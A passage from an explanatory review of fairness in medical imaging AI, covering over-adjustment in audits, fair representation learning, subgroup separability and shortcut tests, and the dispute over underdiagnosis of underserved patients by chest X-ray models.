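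No fairness metric can establish whether a model is lawful. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (Weerts, Xenidis and Tarissan, 2023) compares fairness metrics with the reasoning of the EU's highest court and finds that the moral assumptions behind both are often unstated. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020) argues that European courts judge discrimination by context, which no fixed formula can fully capture. As a starting point for scrutiny, it proposes that organisations publish conditional demographic disparity, which measures how far a system departs from conditional demographic parity.

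### Adjusting an injustice away

An audit can miss unfairness if it controls for the wrong variable. Suppose a model detects disease in 90% of ill patients with sharp scans and 60% of those with poor ones. The hospitals that serve group 1 have newer machines, so 80% of its ill patients have sharp scans, compared with 30% in group 2.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity on sharp scans | 90% | 90% |
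| Sensitivity on poor scans | 60% | 60% |
| Overall sensitivity | 84% | 69% |

Controlling for scan quality removes the whole 15-point gap. A hospital could then truthfully report that the model treats similar scans alike. But the model would still miss 31% of the disease in group 2, compared with 16% in group 1, because group 2 has worse equipment. Statisticians call this over-adjustment. The analyst has controlled for a variable on the pathway from group to outcome, which removes the effect along that pathway from the result.

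Wachter and colleagues warn that the choice of conditioning variable can obscure inequality, especially when the variable is a product of past injustice. They also recognise that developers may pick variables that make their systems look good. The same concern applies to the Berkeley admissions figures, because comparing men and women within departments removes the effect of department choice whether or not that effect is fair.

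This objection is strong against reporting only the adjusted figure but much weaker against the method itself, because the two figures measure different things. The 15-point gap is the difference that patients experience. The adjusted gap of zero suggests that this difference arises through scan quality, so new machines, or a model that performs better on poor scans, would help more than correcting the labels. If V were the patient's age and the disease began later in one group for biological reasons, few people would object to the adjustment. Analysts therefore have to judge which pathways are legitimate before they choose V.

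Adjusting for a collider, such as the view of a chest X-ray, can create a gap instead of hiding one.

Pfohl and colleagues recommend reporting controlled evaluations alongside ordinary comparisons between groups, and choosing the control variables based on knowledge of how the data arose. Wachter and colleagues want developers to publish the variables they condition on, so that regulators and the people affected can challenge them. In the scanner example, the hospital would have to publish both the 15-point gap and the adjusted gap of zero, and state that it had adjusted for scan quality.

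## Choosing a remedy that fits the cause

The right remedy for a disparity depends on which pathway in the causal graph produced it and whether that pathway is fair. In *No Fair Lunch*, Jones and colleagues recommend a different response in each case.

| Situation | Response | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Every pathway is fair | Ordinary training | The clinic must resemble the training data |
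| Unfair prevalence disparity | More data, or reweighting of existing data | Someone must know what the prevalence should be |
| Unfair presentation disparity | Better data, such as scans taken under one referral policy | Existing images may be beyond repair |
| Unfair annotation disparity | New labels under one consistent policy | Correcting old labels requires strong assumptions about the errors |

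A remedy that doesn't fit the cause can leave much of the bias in place. In the earlier example, a sign appears on the scans of 80% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones, and a patient in group 1 with the sign has a 67% chance of illness. Prevalence, presentation and annotation disparities each lowered the score for the same sign to 50% in group 2. Suppose the prevalence disparity came from selection, because ill people in group 2 were half as likely as healthy ones to enter the dataset. Counting each ill patient in group 2 twice restores the score to 67%.

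Now suppose that doctors labelled a quarter of the ill patients in group 2 as healthy, so the recorded prevalence is 15% instead of 20%. An analyst who blamed selection would weight the recorded cases to make up 20% of the group. The score would rise only to 59%, because 40 ill patients with the sign would still count as healthy. Relabelling the missed patients would restore it to 67%. Dividing the original score by 0.75 would also give 67%, but only if the analyst knew the doctors' error rate and the errors were random.

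Changing the weights or labels does not help if doctors scan patients in group 2 so early that the sign is visible in only 40% of those who are ill. Of 200 ill patients in this group, 120 have scans without the sign, and only a later scan could show it.

When every pathway is fair, the model should use whatever the scan reveals about the group. Jones and colleagues add that the scan alone may not reveal enough. If a brain scan does not show age clearly, for example, a developer may need to supply the patient's age as an extra input or train a separate model for each age group.

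### Removing group information from a model

Fair representation learning, which Zemel and colleagues introduced in 2013, takes the opposite approach and tries to remove all information about the patient's group from the model. A neural network turns an image into a list of numbers, called its representation R, and then calculates a score from R. In the adversarial version, a second part of the network learns to predict the patient's group from R, while the rest learns to produce an R that predicts the disease well but not the group.

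If training succeeds completely, R ⊥ A, so every score calculated from R satisfies demographic parity. A class-conditional version requires only R ⊥ A | Y, which leads to equalised odds.

Zemel and colleagues wanted to enforce demographic parity and accepted some loss of accuracy to do so. Later researchers instead used the method to improve accuracy in each group on data like the training data, or to make models trained on biased data work well on unbiased data. In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning*, Jones and colleagues ask whether the method suits either purpose.

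### The futility proof

Jones and colleagues prove that fair representation learning cannot be both effective and harmless if the test data have the same distribution as the training data. The proof uses mutual information, I(U; V), which measures how much can be learned about U from V and is zero only if they are independent. R_o is the representation from ordinary training, and R_f is the fair one.

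- *Effective* means that R_f omits group information that ordinary training would have included: I(A; R_o) > I(A; R_f) = 0 in the training data.
- *Harmless* means that R_f contains as much information about the label as the whole image does: I(Y; R_f) = I(Y; X_Z, X_A) in the test data.

The proof assumes that the image divides into signs of disease, X_Z, and signs of the group, X_A, and that ordinary training keeps exactly the features that help to predict the label. It has four steps.

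1. Because X_A reveals the group, a representation that is independent of the group cannot use X_A. R_f therefore depends only on X_Z.
2. Ordinary training uses X_A only if it helps to predict the label once X_Z is known. If the method is effective, the training data must therefore violate the no-bias criterion, Y ⊥ X_A | X_Z.
3. The information in the whole image is I(Y; X_Z) + I(Y; X_A | X_Z). R_f can contain at most the first term. If the method is harmless, the second term must be zero, so the test data satisfy the no-bias criterion.
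4. If both datasets have the same distribution, the criterion would have to hold and fail at once, which is impossible.

In the annotation example, the perfect scores for the recorded labels among people with the sign are 67% in group 1 and 50% in group 2. A model that cannot distinguish the groups gives all of these people 58%, which is worse for both groups on test data with the same labelling errors. It could be an improvement only on data without those errors.

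The result does not depend on the network's design or on the equations behind the graph, and it also covers datasets in which the image causes the label. It explains why several earlier benchmarks, which split one dataset at random into training and test sets, showed no consistent benefit over ordinary training. But it does not predict how large the loss will be. Jones and colleagues accept that the second assumption can fail when a model has too little data or training, though they doubt that this matters much for large networks trained on large datasets. When the assumption fails, an ordinary model may rely on useless group features, and removing them could help.

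### The cost of independence when the group affects the disease

The first two steps of the proof don't always hold when A affects Z. If a disease is more common in one group, its signs are more common there too, so X_Z contains information about the group. The no-bias criterion still holds if every X-ray shows the condition with certainty, as with a badly displaced fracture. Ordinary training then uses only X_Z, but the representation differs between groups because one group has more fractures. Contrary to the second step, fair representation learning would remove this group information by hiding some of the fractures, even though the data satisfy the criterion.

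Hiding them may require X_A. In the previous section's example, 20% of group 1 and 5% of group 2 were ill, and the model flagged 240 and 135 patients per thousand. Suppose that this difference is biological. To satisfy demographic parity, the model could stop flagging 105 randomly chosen patients with the sign in group 1, of whom about 70 would be ill. Sensitivity in group 1 would fall from 80% to 45%. The model could instead flag 105 more patients in group 2 who lack the sign, but only about one of them would be ill. Both changes require information about which group each patient belongs to, so the fair representation depends on X_A.

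A shorter argument avoids both steps and reaches much the same conclusion. If R_f has lost no information about the label, the perfect score P(Y = 1 | X) can be calculated from it. Since R_f is independent of the group, so is that score. Fair representation learning can therefore be harmless only where a perfect ordinary model would already satisfy demographic parity, in which case that model's predictions need no correction. When images reveal the group, a perfect model's average score in each group equals the group's recorded prevalence, so fair representation learning cannot be harmless if recorded prevalence differs between groups.

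Real X-rays give an idea of how much error demographic parity can introduce. Parikh and colleagues removed half of the women's positive images from both the training and test data in CheXpert. Oedema, or fluid in the lungs, was then present in 20.5% of women's test images and 30.9% of men's. By the bound described earlier, the error rates for women and men must add up to at least 10.4 percentage points for any classifier that satisfies demographic parity. These errors are relative to the altered data, in which the researchers had created most of the difference. If a difference of that size were biological, the errors would be real misdiagnoses.

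The class-conditional version avoids this problem because it lets a model predict disease more often in one group than in another. It still prevents the model from treating the same sign differently according to each group's prevalence.

### Subgroup separability

How much a model can be affected by bias in one group's data depends on how clearly the images show who belongs to that group. The law of total probability makes this precise:

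P(Y | X) = Σₐ P(Y | X, a) · P(a | X).

The term P(a | X) is subgroup separability. If an image contains enough information to identify the group almost perfectly, this term is close to 1 for one group and close to 0 for the rest, and the model can learn a separate rule for each group. If the image contains no information about the group, P(a | X) is the group's share of the dataset, and the model applies the same weighted average of the groups' rules to everyone.

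Jones and Glocker measured separability, as an AUROC, in eleven combinations of dataset and attribute.

| Dataset | Sex | Age (under 60 or older) | Race or skin type |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAPILA (retinal photographs) | 0.642 | 0.812 | – |
| HAM10000 (skin) | 0.723 | 0.803 | – |
| Fitzpatrick17k (skin) | – | – | 0.891 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 0.980 | 0.920 | 0.936 |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | 0.986 | 0.930 | 0.951 |

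When Jones and Glocker mislabelled 25% of one group's ill patients, in the test described earlier, accuracy fell significantly only where separability was above 0.9. Below that level, the model mostly learned the correct rule from everyone else, because the mislabelled patients were a small part of each dataset. Above it, the mislabelled group lost more accuracy as separability rose, while the other group was mostly unaffected. The exception was sex in MIMIC-CXR, where men's accuracy also fell although their labels were correct. They think the model had learned separate rules for men and women, so it had fewer patients to learn each rule from.

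The effect of mislabelling also depends on the size of the mislabelled group. If that group makes up 10% of an inseparable dataset in the annotation example, everyone with the sign gets a score of 65%, close to the correct 67%. If it makes up 90%, the score falls to 52%. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025), a study of breast density on mammograms, likewise found that size and separability have distinct effects on fairness under label bias.

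Low separability can also hide the damage from an auditor. *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification* (2023), which introduced the concept, argues that group fairness metrics may be inappropriate for such datasets. A score of 52% understates the risk equally in both groups, so comparing the groups would not reveal the problem.

### Experiments with five datasets

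Jones and colleagues tested fair representation learning on the same five datasets and eleven combinations. They treated the original data as unbiased and made three biased versions of each dataset by changing the data for half of the ill patients in one group. They removed these patients to create a prevalence disparity, blurred their images to create a presentation disparity, or labelled them healthy to create an annotation disparity. They then trained ordinary, adversarial and class-conditional models on all four versions with five random seeds each, for a total of 660 training runs.

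When training and test data were both unaltered, the adversarial method never clearly improved accuracy for either group, as the proof predicts. Accuracy fell most where separability was lowest. Jones and colleagues suggest that signs of disease and signs of the group are harder to separate in such images, so removing the signs of the group also damages the signs of disease.

When the models were trained on biased data and tested on unaltered data, the adversarial method improved accuracy for the altered group only when the bias was a presentation disparity and separability was high. It offered little benefit under prevalence or annotation disparities, and where separability was low it made both groups substantially worse off. The class-conditional method showed the same trends.

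These later results contradict *No Fair Lunch* on two points. In that paper, Jones and colleagues listed fair representation learning among the remedies for unfair prevalence disparities and said that adversarial training had shown promise on benchmarks of that kind. They also suspected that hidden presentation disparities explained some of its failures.

One possible explanation is that demographic parity forces a model to discard signs of disease whenever prevalence differs in the training data. This cannot fully explain the result, because the class-conditional method does not have that problem and did no better. The success under presentation disparities may not extend to cases where a disease really is harder to see in one group. As noted earlier, the added blur could itself serve as a sign of disease, and the adversarial method may have helped by suppressing this false clue. For unfair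 prevalence disparities, the evidence now better supports resampling and collecting new data.

Better evidence will be hard to get. A proper test needs a biased training set and an unbiased test set, but a hospital with unbiased data could train on that instead. Researchers therefore add artificial bias to datasets that may already be biased.

### Encoding a patient's group and using it

Researchers became interested in removing group information partly because they found that disease models *encode* it, meaning that a simple classifier can predict a patient's age, sex or race from the model's representation. But a model can encode a patient's age without using it to predict disease.

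Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) devised a way to tell the difference in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*. They call the use of a sensitive attribute a shortcut if it affects fairness without considerably improving performance. Their test gives a disease model a second output that predicts the patient's age. They vary this output's influence on training, which can be positive or negative, to make the model encode age more or less strongly. They trained 125 such models and checked whether those that encoded age more strongly were also less fair.

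They applied the test to a model that detects effusion, or fluid around the lungs, in chest X-rays. They also made two altered training sets by leaving out some patients. One matched the ages of patients with and without effusion, and the other widened the age difference.

| Training data | Mean age difference between patients with and without effusion | Correlation between age encoding and unfairness |
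|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Approximately none | Not significant |
| Original | 3.1 years | 0.22 |
| Biased | 11.2 years | 0.67 |

How strongly a model encoded age did not indicate how unfair it was. Among models that could predict age to within about nine years, the average disparity per decade of age was 1.6% after training on balanced data and 47% after training on biased data. Balancing the data also worked better than suppressing the encoding. Models trained on balanced data were fairer than those trained on the original data and had the same AUROC of 0.88, whereas suppressing age in models trained on the biased data only halved the unfairness.

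The test gave contrasting results in two further applications. Among models that detect an enlarged heart, unfairness between Black and White patients increased as the models encoded race more strongly, and some models that encoded it less were fairer without being less accurate. In the skin application, people with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than other patients. The model encoded age strongly and was much less sensitive to acne in older people, but changing how strongly it encoded age had no significant effect on fairness. Brown and colleagues suggest looking for other causes in such a case, such as acne that looks different in older patients, unreliable labels or missing data. If the cause is an unusual presentation, they recommend collecting more examples of it or giving difficult cases more weight in training. The test detects a shortcut but does not measure its strength,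 and unfairness may also have other causes.

In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured encoding and use separately for 24 patient characteristics. They studied foundation models (large networks pretrained for general use) on 230,697 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. They kept each network fixed and trained a linear classifier on its representation to detect ten findings, such as oedema. To measure use, they subtracted the part of the representation that was linearly predictable from a characteristic, retrained the classifier and recorded the fall in AUROC.

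| Characteristic | Encoding (AUROC) | Use (fall in AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | Less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

The classifiers relied most on characteristics that were strongly associated with the finding in the hospital's own data. The strength of that association explained about half of the variation in how much the classifiers relied on each characteristic, while differences between networks explained almost none.

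AUROC still differed between the best-served and worst-served of four racial groups by an average of 0.069, about 46 times the effect of removing race. In the six models tested, subtracting race from the representation reduced this gap only from 0.071 to 0.070. Kim and colleagues conclude that the gap probably reflects differences in findings and labels between groups, along with random variation in the smaller groups.

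That conclusion is plausible, but the removal test gives it little support. Subtracting race shifts the representations of everyone in a racial group by the same amount. A linear classifier's scores for the group then all move together, so the ranking within the group and its AUROC cannot change unless the classifier is retrained. But the shift could change how many patients in each group score above a cut-off. The groups' false positive rates differed substantially, so testing whether removing race narrows those gaps would be more informative.

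The method also leaves much group information in place. After the subtraction, a nonlinear network could still predict sex with an AUROC of 0.97 and race with an AUROC of 0.91. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026), another study of fixed chest X-ray networks, reports the same limitation for a different linear method. Hospitals often train the whole network further on their own data, and the network could then learn to use the remaining group information.

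### Fairness at new hospitals

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model made fair at one hospital stays fair at others. They trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, using ordinary training and five alternatives that included resampling and adversarial training, and tested them on five other chest X-ray collections. They measured unfairness as the difference between two groups in the rate of the more harmful type of error, such as missed disease.

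At the original hospital, models that encoded more group information had larger gaps in error rates between groups, with correlations from 0.59 to 0.82 in the reported examples. Several methods closed these gaps while keeping a similar AUROC, but other measures got worse. In models that detect whether an X-ray is normal, smaller gaps in error rates were associated with larger differences in calibration between groups.

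Accuracy carried over well to the new hospitals, but fairness often did not. For effusion and age, the correlation between a model's fairness at the original hospital and its fairness elsewhere was 0.98. For collapsed lung and the combination of sex and race, it was −0.50, so models that were fairer at the original hospital tended to be less fair elsewhere. The correlation was negative in five of the 16 pairings of disease and demographic attribute, and weak in three more. One model trained on CheXpert had almost no gap between men and women on that dataset. On MIMIC-CXR, its rate of wrongly classifying ill patients as healthy rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men.

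Yang and colleagues compared eight rules for choosing a model when a developer has data from only one hospital, testing them across 42 combinations of dataset, task and attribute. Choosing the model that encoded the least group information led to smaller fairness gaps at new hospitals than choosing the model with the smallest gap at the original hospital. Adversarial training had the best record of the six training methods.

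This result need not contradict the experiments by Jones and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. Jones and colleagues measured accuracy in each group, whereas Yang and colleagues compared gaps between groups, which can shrink because the better-served group does worse. Yang and colleagues guarded against this by excluding models whose overall AUROC was much below the best, though that rule still permits some levelling down. The new hospitals' labels may also have had their own biases, so a small gap there does not necessarily mean that the models detected disease equally well in each group.

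Later work weakens the case that encoding causes unfairness. In the 2026 study by Kim and colleagues, two networks tied for the greatest use of race, and one of them had the smallest racial gap in AUROC. The selection rule that Yang and colleagues recommend may still work, because networks that encode less about the group may differ in other helpful ways. Their finding that fairness at one hospital does not guarantee fairness at another remains the best-supported part of their study, and it agrees with the dermatology results from Colombia and Australia.

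### Creating images to balance the data

When one group has few examples of a disease, developers can generate some. CIPHER, whose causal graph has the problems described earlier, does this with a diffusion model. Such a model starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps. At each step it predicts the noise twice, with and without a text prompt such as "effusion, female, Asian", and exaggerates the difference:

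noise estimate = N(no prompt) + s × [N(prompt) − N(no prompt)].

A larger s makes the image follow the prompt more closely.

Editing a real scan takes more work. The program first runs the process backwards to find noise that leads to that scan. It then adjusts the "no prompt" input at each step until the model reproduces the scan accurately. Finally, it changes one part of the prompt, for example from "Asian" to "White", and generates the image again with everything else as before. Jia and colleagues combine four kinds of synthetic image:

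- new images from a prompt that names only the disease;
- new images from a prompt that names the disease and the group;
- real scans with the group edited and the disease kept;
- real scans with the disease edited and the group kept.

They added one synthetic image for every real one and trained a disease classifier on the mixture. They mainly compared it with a classifier whose synthetic images were all of the first kind. The gap in the table is the difference in AUROC between the best-served and worst-served groups.

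| Test data | Attribute | Reduction in gap | Change in average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, same source | Age | 0.019 (21.8%) | +0.003 |
| | Race | 0.013 (32.5%) | |
| Chest X-rays, new hospital | Age | 0.038 (35.8%) | +0.001 |
| | Race | 0.028 (43.7%) | |
| Skin images | Age | 0.010 (8.5%) | +0.027 |
| | Sex | 0.023 (46.6%) | |
| | Skin tone | 0.074 (61.6%) | |

The average reduction is 35.8%. The gaps also narrowed at a new hospital, which is encouraging because Yang and colleagues had found fairness unreliable in such settings. Jia and colleagues say that CIPHER also produced smaller gaps than four established methods, MixUp, CutMix, JTT and SELF, but give no figures for those methods.

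These results should be treated with caution, partly because the percentages are relative to another synthetic dataset, not to real images alone. With seven age bands, the difference between the best and worst band also depends heavily on chance if some bands contain few patients. Jia and colleagues adapted the generator to skin images using all 10,480 images in the dataset, so it may have learned from images later used for testing. Finally, balancing groups and diseases in this way addresses prevalence disparities but doesn't correct labelling errors. If doctors had mislabelled one group's scans, the generator would learn what "effusion" looks like from the wrong labels and reproduce the error in the new images.

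### Testing a model with edited images

Edited images can also reveal whether a finished model depends on a patient's group. Ma, Quinzan and colleagues (2026), in *AI alignment in medical imaging*, test for counterfactual invariance, which requires that

E[Ŷ | A set to a, rest of image fixed] = E[Ŷ | A set to a′, rest of image fixed]

for every pair of groups. As with counterfactual fairness, failing this test is a fault only if the pathway is unfair.

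Their generator compresses each X-ray into a code, shifts the code to remove information about race, and produces a version of the X-ray for each racial group. A statistical test checks whether the disease model's predictions differ between versions. The researchers tried the procedure on 1,000 simple classifiers with simulated data and on 100 X-ray classifiers for each of two datasets.

| Data | Biased models detected | False alarms |
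|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 96.1% | 22.0% |
| CheXpert | 96.3% | 15.3% |
| MIMIC-CXR | 95.7% | 14.7% |

The statistical test should raise false alarms for only 5% of invariant models. Part of the excess false alarms may come from the definition, because Ma and colleagues counted a model as near-invariant if its prediction was unaffected in at least 80% of cases, and some of these models did depend slightly on the group. The real X-rays pose a more serious problem. Nobody knows their true counterfactuals, so the researchers used the generator's own codes to decide which models were biased. A mistake in the generator could therefore affect both the test and the standard used to judge it.

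Ma and colleagues also checked how realistic the edited X-rays were. A classifier trained to tell real from synthetic images did little better than chance, with an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.58. Another classifier could distinguish real X-rays of two racial groups with an AUROC of at least 0.96, but this fell to between 0.55 and 0.59 when edited images replaced one group's real X-rays.

These checks compare collections of images, whereas a counterfactual concerns one patient. Suppose that half of the patients in each of two racial groups have dense bones, and that race has no effect on bone density. One generator changes a patient's race and keeps their bone density. Another changes race but also makes dense bones thin and thin bones dense. Half of the patients in both generators' images have dense bones, so the two collections look equally realistic, and a race classifier would assign the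 new race equally often in each. But the second generator gets every patient's bone density wrong, so a disease model that relies on bone density would change its predictions and appear to depend on race.

The check for synthetic images also used only healthy patients, so it could not show whether the generator preserves signs of disease. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their test can reject a fair model or pass an unfair one if the code still contains information about race or the generator adds something that looks like disease. They recommend that radiologists inspect the edited images. A radiologist could notice a missing tumour but could not know how the patient's chest would have looked if the patient had belonged to another group. Researchers could check an edit that changes the scanner by scanning the same person on both machines and comparing the result with the generated image,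 but they cannot make such a comparison for race or sex.

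## A full example: the dispute over underdiagnosis in chest X-ray models

Chest X-ray models wrongly label ill patients as healthy more often when the patients are female, young, Black, Hispanic or on low incomes. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues reported this pattern in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (*Nature Medicine*, 2021) and concluded that the models underdiagnose patients who are already underserved. Critics replied in two letters to the journal that the evidence could not support this conclusion. Later studies, some using the same X-rays, have tested several of the rival explanations.

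### The 2021 finding

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained networks on MIMIC-CXR (371,858 images), CheXpert (223,648), ChestX-ray14 (112,120) and all three combined. They split each collection at random into training, validation and test sets, keeping all of a patient's images in the same set. The networks learned to predict disease labels and a "no finding" label, which an image receives if none of its disease labels is positive. Software had extracted the labels from radiologists' reports. Diseases marked as uncertain counted as absent, so a patient whose report mentioned only possible pneumonia would count as healthy.

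The model calls a patient healthy if the "no finding" score is above a shared threshold. The study compares two error rates:

underdiagnosis rate = share of patients with a recorded disease whom the model calls healthy

overdiagnosis rate = share of patients without a recorded disease whom the model calls ill.

The "no finding" label describes the absence of disease, so the underdiagnosis rate is the label's false positive rate. The study focuses on this error because a hospital that used such a model for triage would give underdiagnosed patients low priority.

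Only MIMIC-CXR had race and insurance data. In that dataset, underdiagnosis was more common among women, Black and Hispanic patients, people under 20 and those with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. Hispanic women were underdiagnosed more often than White women. Women and younger patients also had the highest underdiagnosis rates in CheXpert, but in ChestX-ray14 men and people over 80 did.

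Glocker and colleagues later measured the rates by race. They used the same type of network and set the threshold so that the model classified 20% of all ill patients as healthy.

| | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underdiagnosis, MIMIC-CXR | 19% | 17% | 25% |
| Overdiagnosis, MIMIC-CXR | 25% | 26% | 20% |
| Underdiagnosis, CheXpert | 20% | 20% | 23% |
| Overdiagnosis, CheXpert | 21% | 20% | 16% |

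Black patients had more underdiagnosis and less overdiagnosis than the other groups. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had found the same inverse pattern in most of their comparisons. They argue that random errors would have raised both rates, so the models must be selectively labelling underserved patients as healthy. The pattern does rule out simple noise, but it also appears whenever one group has higher "no finding" scores, which could happen for good or bad reasons.

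They also describe the result as bias amplification. Their labels come from clinical records, which may already reflect doctors' underdiagnosis of these groups. A model trained on these labels could miss the patients doctors missed, as well as others doctors had diagnosed correctly.

### The objections

*Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker, 2022) argues that we can learn little about a model from a gap in these rates unless we know how its dataset is biased. The groups may differ in age, in how much disease they have, or in how accurately doctors diagnosed them. In CheXpert, for example, 21% of Black women under 40 have the label "no finding", compared with 9% of those over 40. For White women the figures are 15% and 7%. Bernhardt and colleagues expect any single threshold to produce different error rates in groups that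 differ this much.

In their view, resampling the data or adjusting the thresholds can correct for differences in age or prevalence, but if doctors overlooked disease in one group, relabelling may be the only solution.

Their most serious objection is to the random split. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 patients in an underserved group are ill, and that doctors recorded the 100 faintest cases as healthy. A random split puts these errors into the training and test sets in equal proportion. The table compares a model that copies the doctors with one that detects every ill patient.

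| | Copies the doctors | Detects all disease |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients called healthy | 100 of 400 | 0 of 400 |
| Recorded underdiagnosis | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Recorded overdiagnosis | 0 of 700 | 100 of 700 (14%) |

An auditor would find no fault with the unfair model and would criticise the fair one. Bernhardt and colleagues add that the training and test labels come from the same source, so anyone who trusts the test labels enough to call a gap "underdiagnosis" should also trust the training labels. In that case, it is unclear how the model could have learned the bias from them.

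They are right that such an audit cannot show that a model is fair. In the example, however, the fair model appears to overdiagnose the underserved group more, whereas the real 2021 models overdiagnosed Black patients less than White patients. It is therefore unlikely that these models looked unfair only because they had found disease that doctors missed.

Bernhardt and colleagues also question the labels' general accuracy. In a comparison with radiologists' annotations of CheXpert images, the software's "no finding" label had an F1 score of only 0.76 (F1 combines sensitivity and positive predictive value).

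The other letter, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (Mukherjee, Shen and Liu, 2022), makes the objection stated in its title. For example, Black patients in MIMIC-CXR are on average about five years younger than White patients, so a model that misses more disease in younger people of every race would tend to miss more in Black patients, even though it treats people of the same age alike.

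### The case for the original conclusion

*Nature Medicine* also published a reply from Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, who had anticipated several of the objections in their 2021 paper. They acknowledged that prevalence differs between groups but maintained that underdiagnosis rates should be equal, because an ill patient whom a model classifies as healthy is at a disadvantage whatever caused the error. Bernhardt and colleagues accepted that the harm to patients may be the same but argued that biased labels make it hard to measure.

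The 2021 paper had itself warned that the labelling software could be a large source of bias and that the disparities probably originate in the data. If doctors overlooked disease in underserved groups, the true underdiagnosis rates in those groups may be even higher than recorded.

A hospital could equalise underdiagnosis by using a different threshold for each group. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues note that this is easy but could produce large gaps in overdiagnosis, and that the hospital would need to know each patient's group. People may also describe their own race differently at different times. Each added attribute multiplies the number of thresholds. Two sexes, five age bands, six racial categories and three types of insurance, as in their MIMIC-CXR data, would require 180 thresholds, many of them estimated from very few patients. Equalising both underdiagnosis and overdiagnosis can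 require deliberately worsening the predictions for one group.

### Five graphs for one gap

The two sides' explanations can be written as causal graphs. V is the radiograph view, and the other symbols are as before.

| Explanation | Main arrows | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Real difference in prevalence | A → Z | Independent tests confirm that the group has less disease |
| Biased labels | A → Y | Independent tests find more overlooked disease in the group |
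| Age and severity | A – age → severity → X | The gap disappears among patients of the same age with equally advanced disease |
| Radiograph view | A → V → X, Z → V | The gap disappears within each view |
| Selection | A → S ← Z | The gap changes with the rules for referring patients |

The dash between group and age means that the two are associated but neither causes the other. In the real-prevalence and biased-label graphs, a gap can arise because chest X-rays reveal race, which lets a model give lower disease scores to a group with less *recorded* disease. In MIMIC-CXR, 38% of Black patients' images and 29% of White patients' images are labelled "no finding", which fits both graphs. Several of the five explanations may be true at once.

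### Age and the mix of diseases

Glocker and colleagues tested the role of age and prevalence by resampling the test sets until the racial groups matched on both. They then compared error rates for "no finding" and for pleural effusion.

| | White, original | Black, original | White, matched | Black, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill patients called healthy, MIMIC-CXR | 19% | 25% | 20% | 21% |
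| Ill patients called healthy, CheXpert | 20% | 23% | 20% | 20% |
| Effusions missed, MIMIC-CXR | 16% | 21% | 15% | 20% |
| Effusions missed, CheXpert | 23% | 29% | 22% | 28% |

Matching removed most or all of the gap for "no finding" but hardly changed the gap for effusion. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, write that such disparities "tend to disappear" after controlling for age, sex and the distribution of disease. That fits the first two rows but not the last two.

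Matching the share of healthy patients cannot alone have closed the "no finding" gap, because the underdiagnosis rate is calculated only among patients with a recorded disease. The change must come from those patients' ages or from which diseases they had. In the MIMIC-CXR test set, among images with a recorded disease, 38% of White patients' images showed an effusion, compared with 26% of Black patients' images. Effusions seem relatively easy to detect, since Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that they were less common among underdiagnosed patients than among ill patients in general, while lung lesions were more common.

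Given these figures, if the model misses the same share of effusions in both groups, and the same share of all other disease, the different mix of effusions and other disease can explain at most about 3.5 points of the 6-point gap between Black and White patients. It can explain that much only if the model misses no effusions. Age, severity or the mix of other diseases would have to explain the rest of what matching removed.

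A 2024 preprint that analysed three large chest X-ray collections similarly attributed part of the poorer model performance for some racial groups to differences in age and in the type and size of the abnormality.

Glocker and colleagues also trained a model on each collection and tested it on the other. The underdiagnosis rates for White and Black patients were again 19% and 25% in MIMIC-CXR, and 20% and 23% in CheXpert. Glocker and colleagues suggest that the composition of the test sets caused the gaps, not biases that the models had learned. But both collections come from US hospitals and have labels from the same kind of software, so swapping the training data would not remove any labelling bias they share.

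### Differences within one hospital

*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of these explanations so far. It covers 117 chest X-ray models, one for each pairing of nine image networks with 13 findings, such as effusion and fracture. Each model is a simple classifier trained on the output of a fixed network. It uses one threshold for all patients, chosen to detect 80% of positive cases in the validation data.

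Within each hospital, they compared the racial groups with the highest and lowest value of each measure. They resampled patients, keeping all of a patient's images together, to see how large a gap would arise by chance.

| | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant race gap in AUROC | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| Models with a significant race gap in sensitivity | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
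| Models with a significant race gap in false positive rate | 107 of 117 | 54 of 117 |
| Median gap in false positives per 100 radiographs without the finding | 12 | 6 |
| Median gap expected by chance | 4 | 3 |

Here a false positive is a false alarm about a specific disease, the opposite of the missed disease in the 2021 study. Groups with fewer false alarms tended to have more missed disease. In MIMIC-CXR, the same racial group had both the lowest false positive rate and the lowest sensitivity in 60 models, compared with about 29 expected by chance. Among patients under 40, the models typically detected 50% of positive cases in Hispanic patients, with a false positive rate of 13%, compared with 70% and 28% in White patients.

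This is the direction the 2021 study reported, but the table shows no significant race gap in sensitivity, the measure closest to underdiagnosis. Lotfinia and colleagues cite a more direct test of one network's "no finding" predictions in MIMIC-CXR. In that test, Sutariya and Petersen used one radiograph per patient and found a significant race difference in specificity, which is 100% minus the underdiagnosis rate, but none in AUROC.

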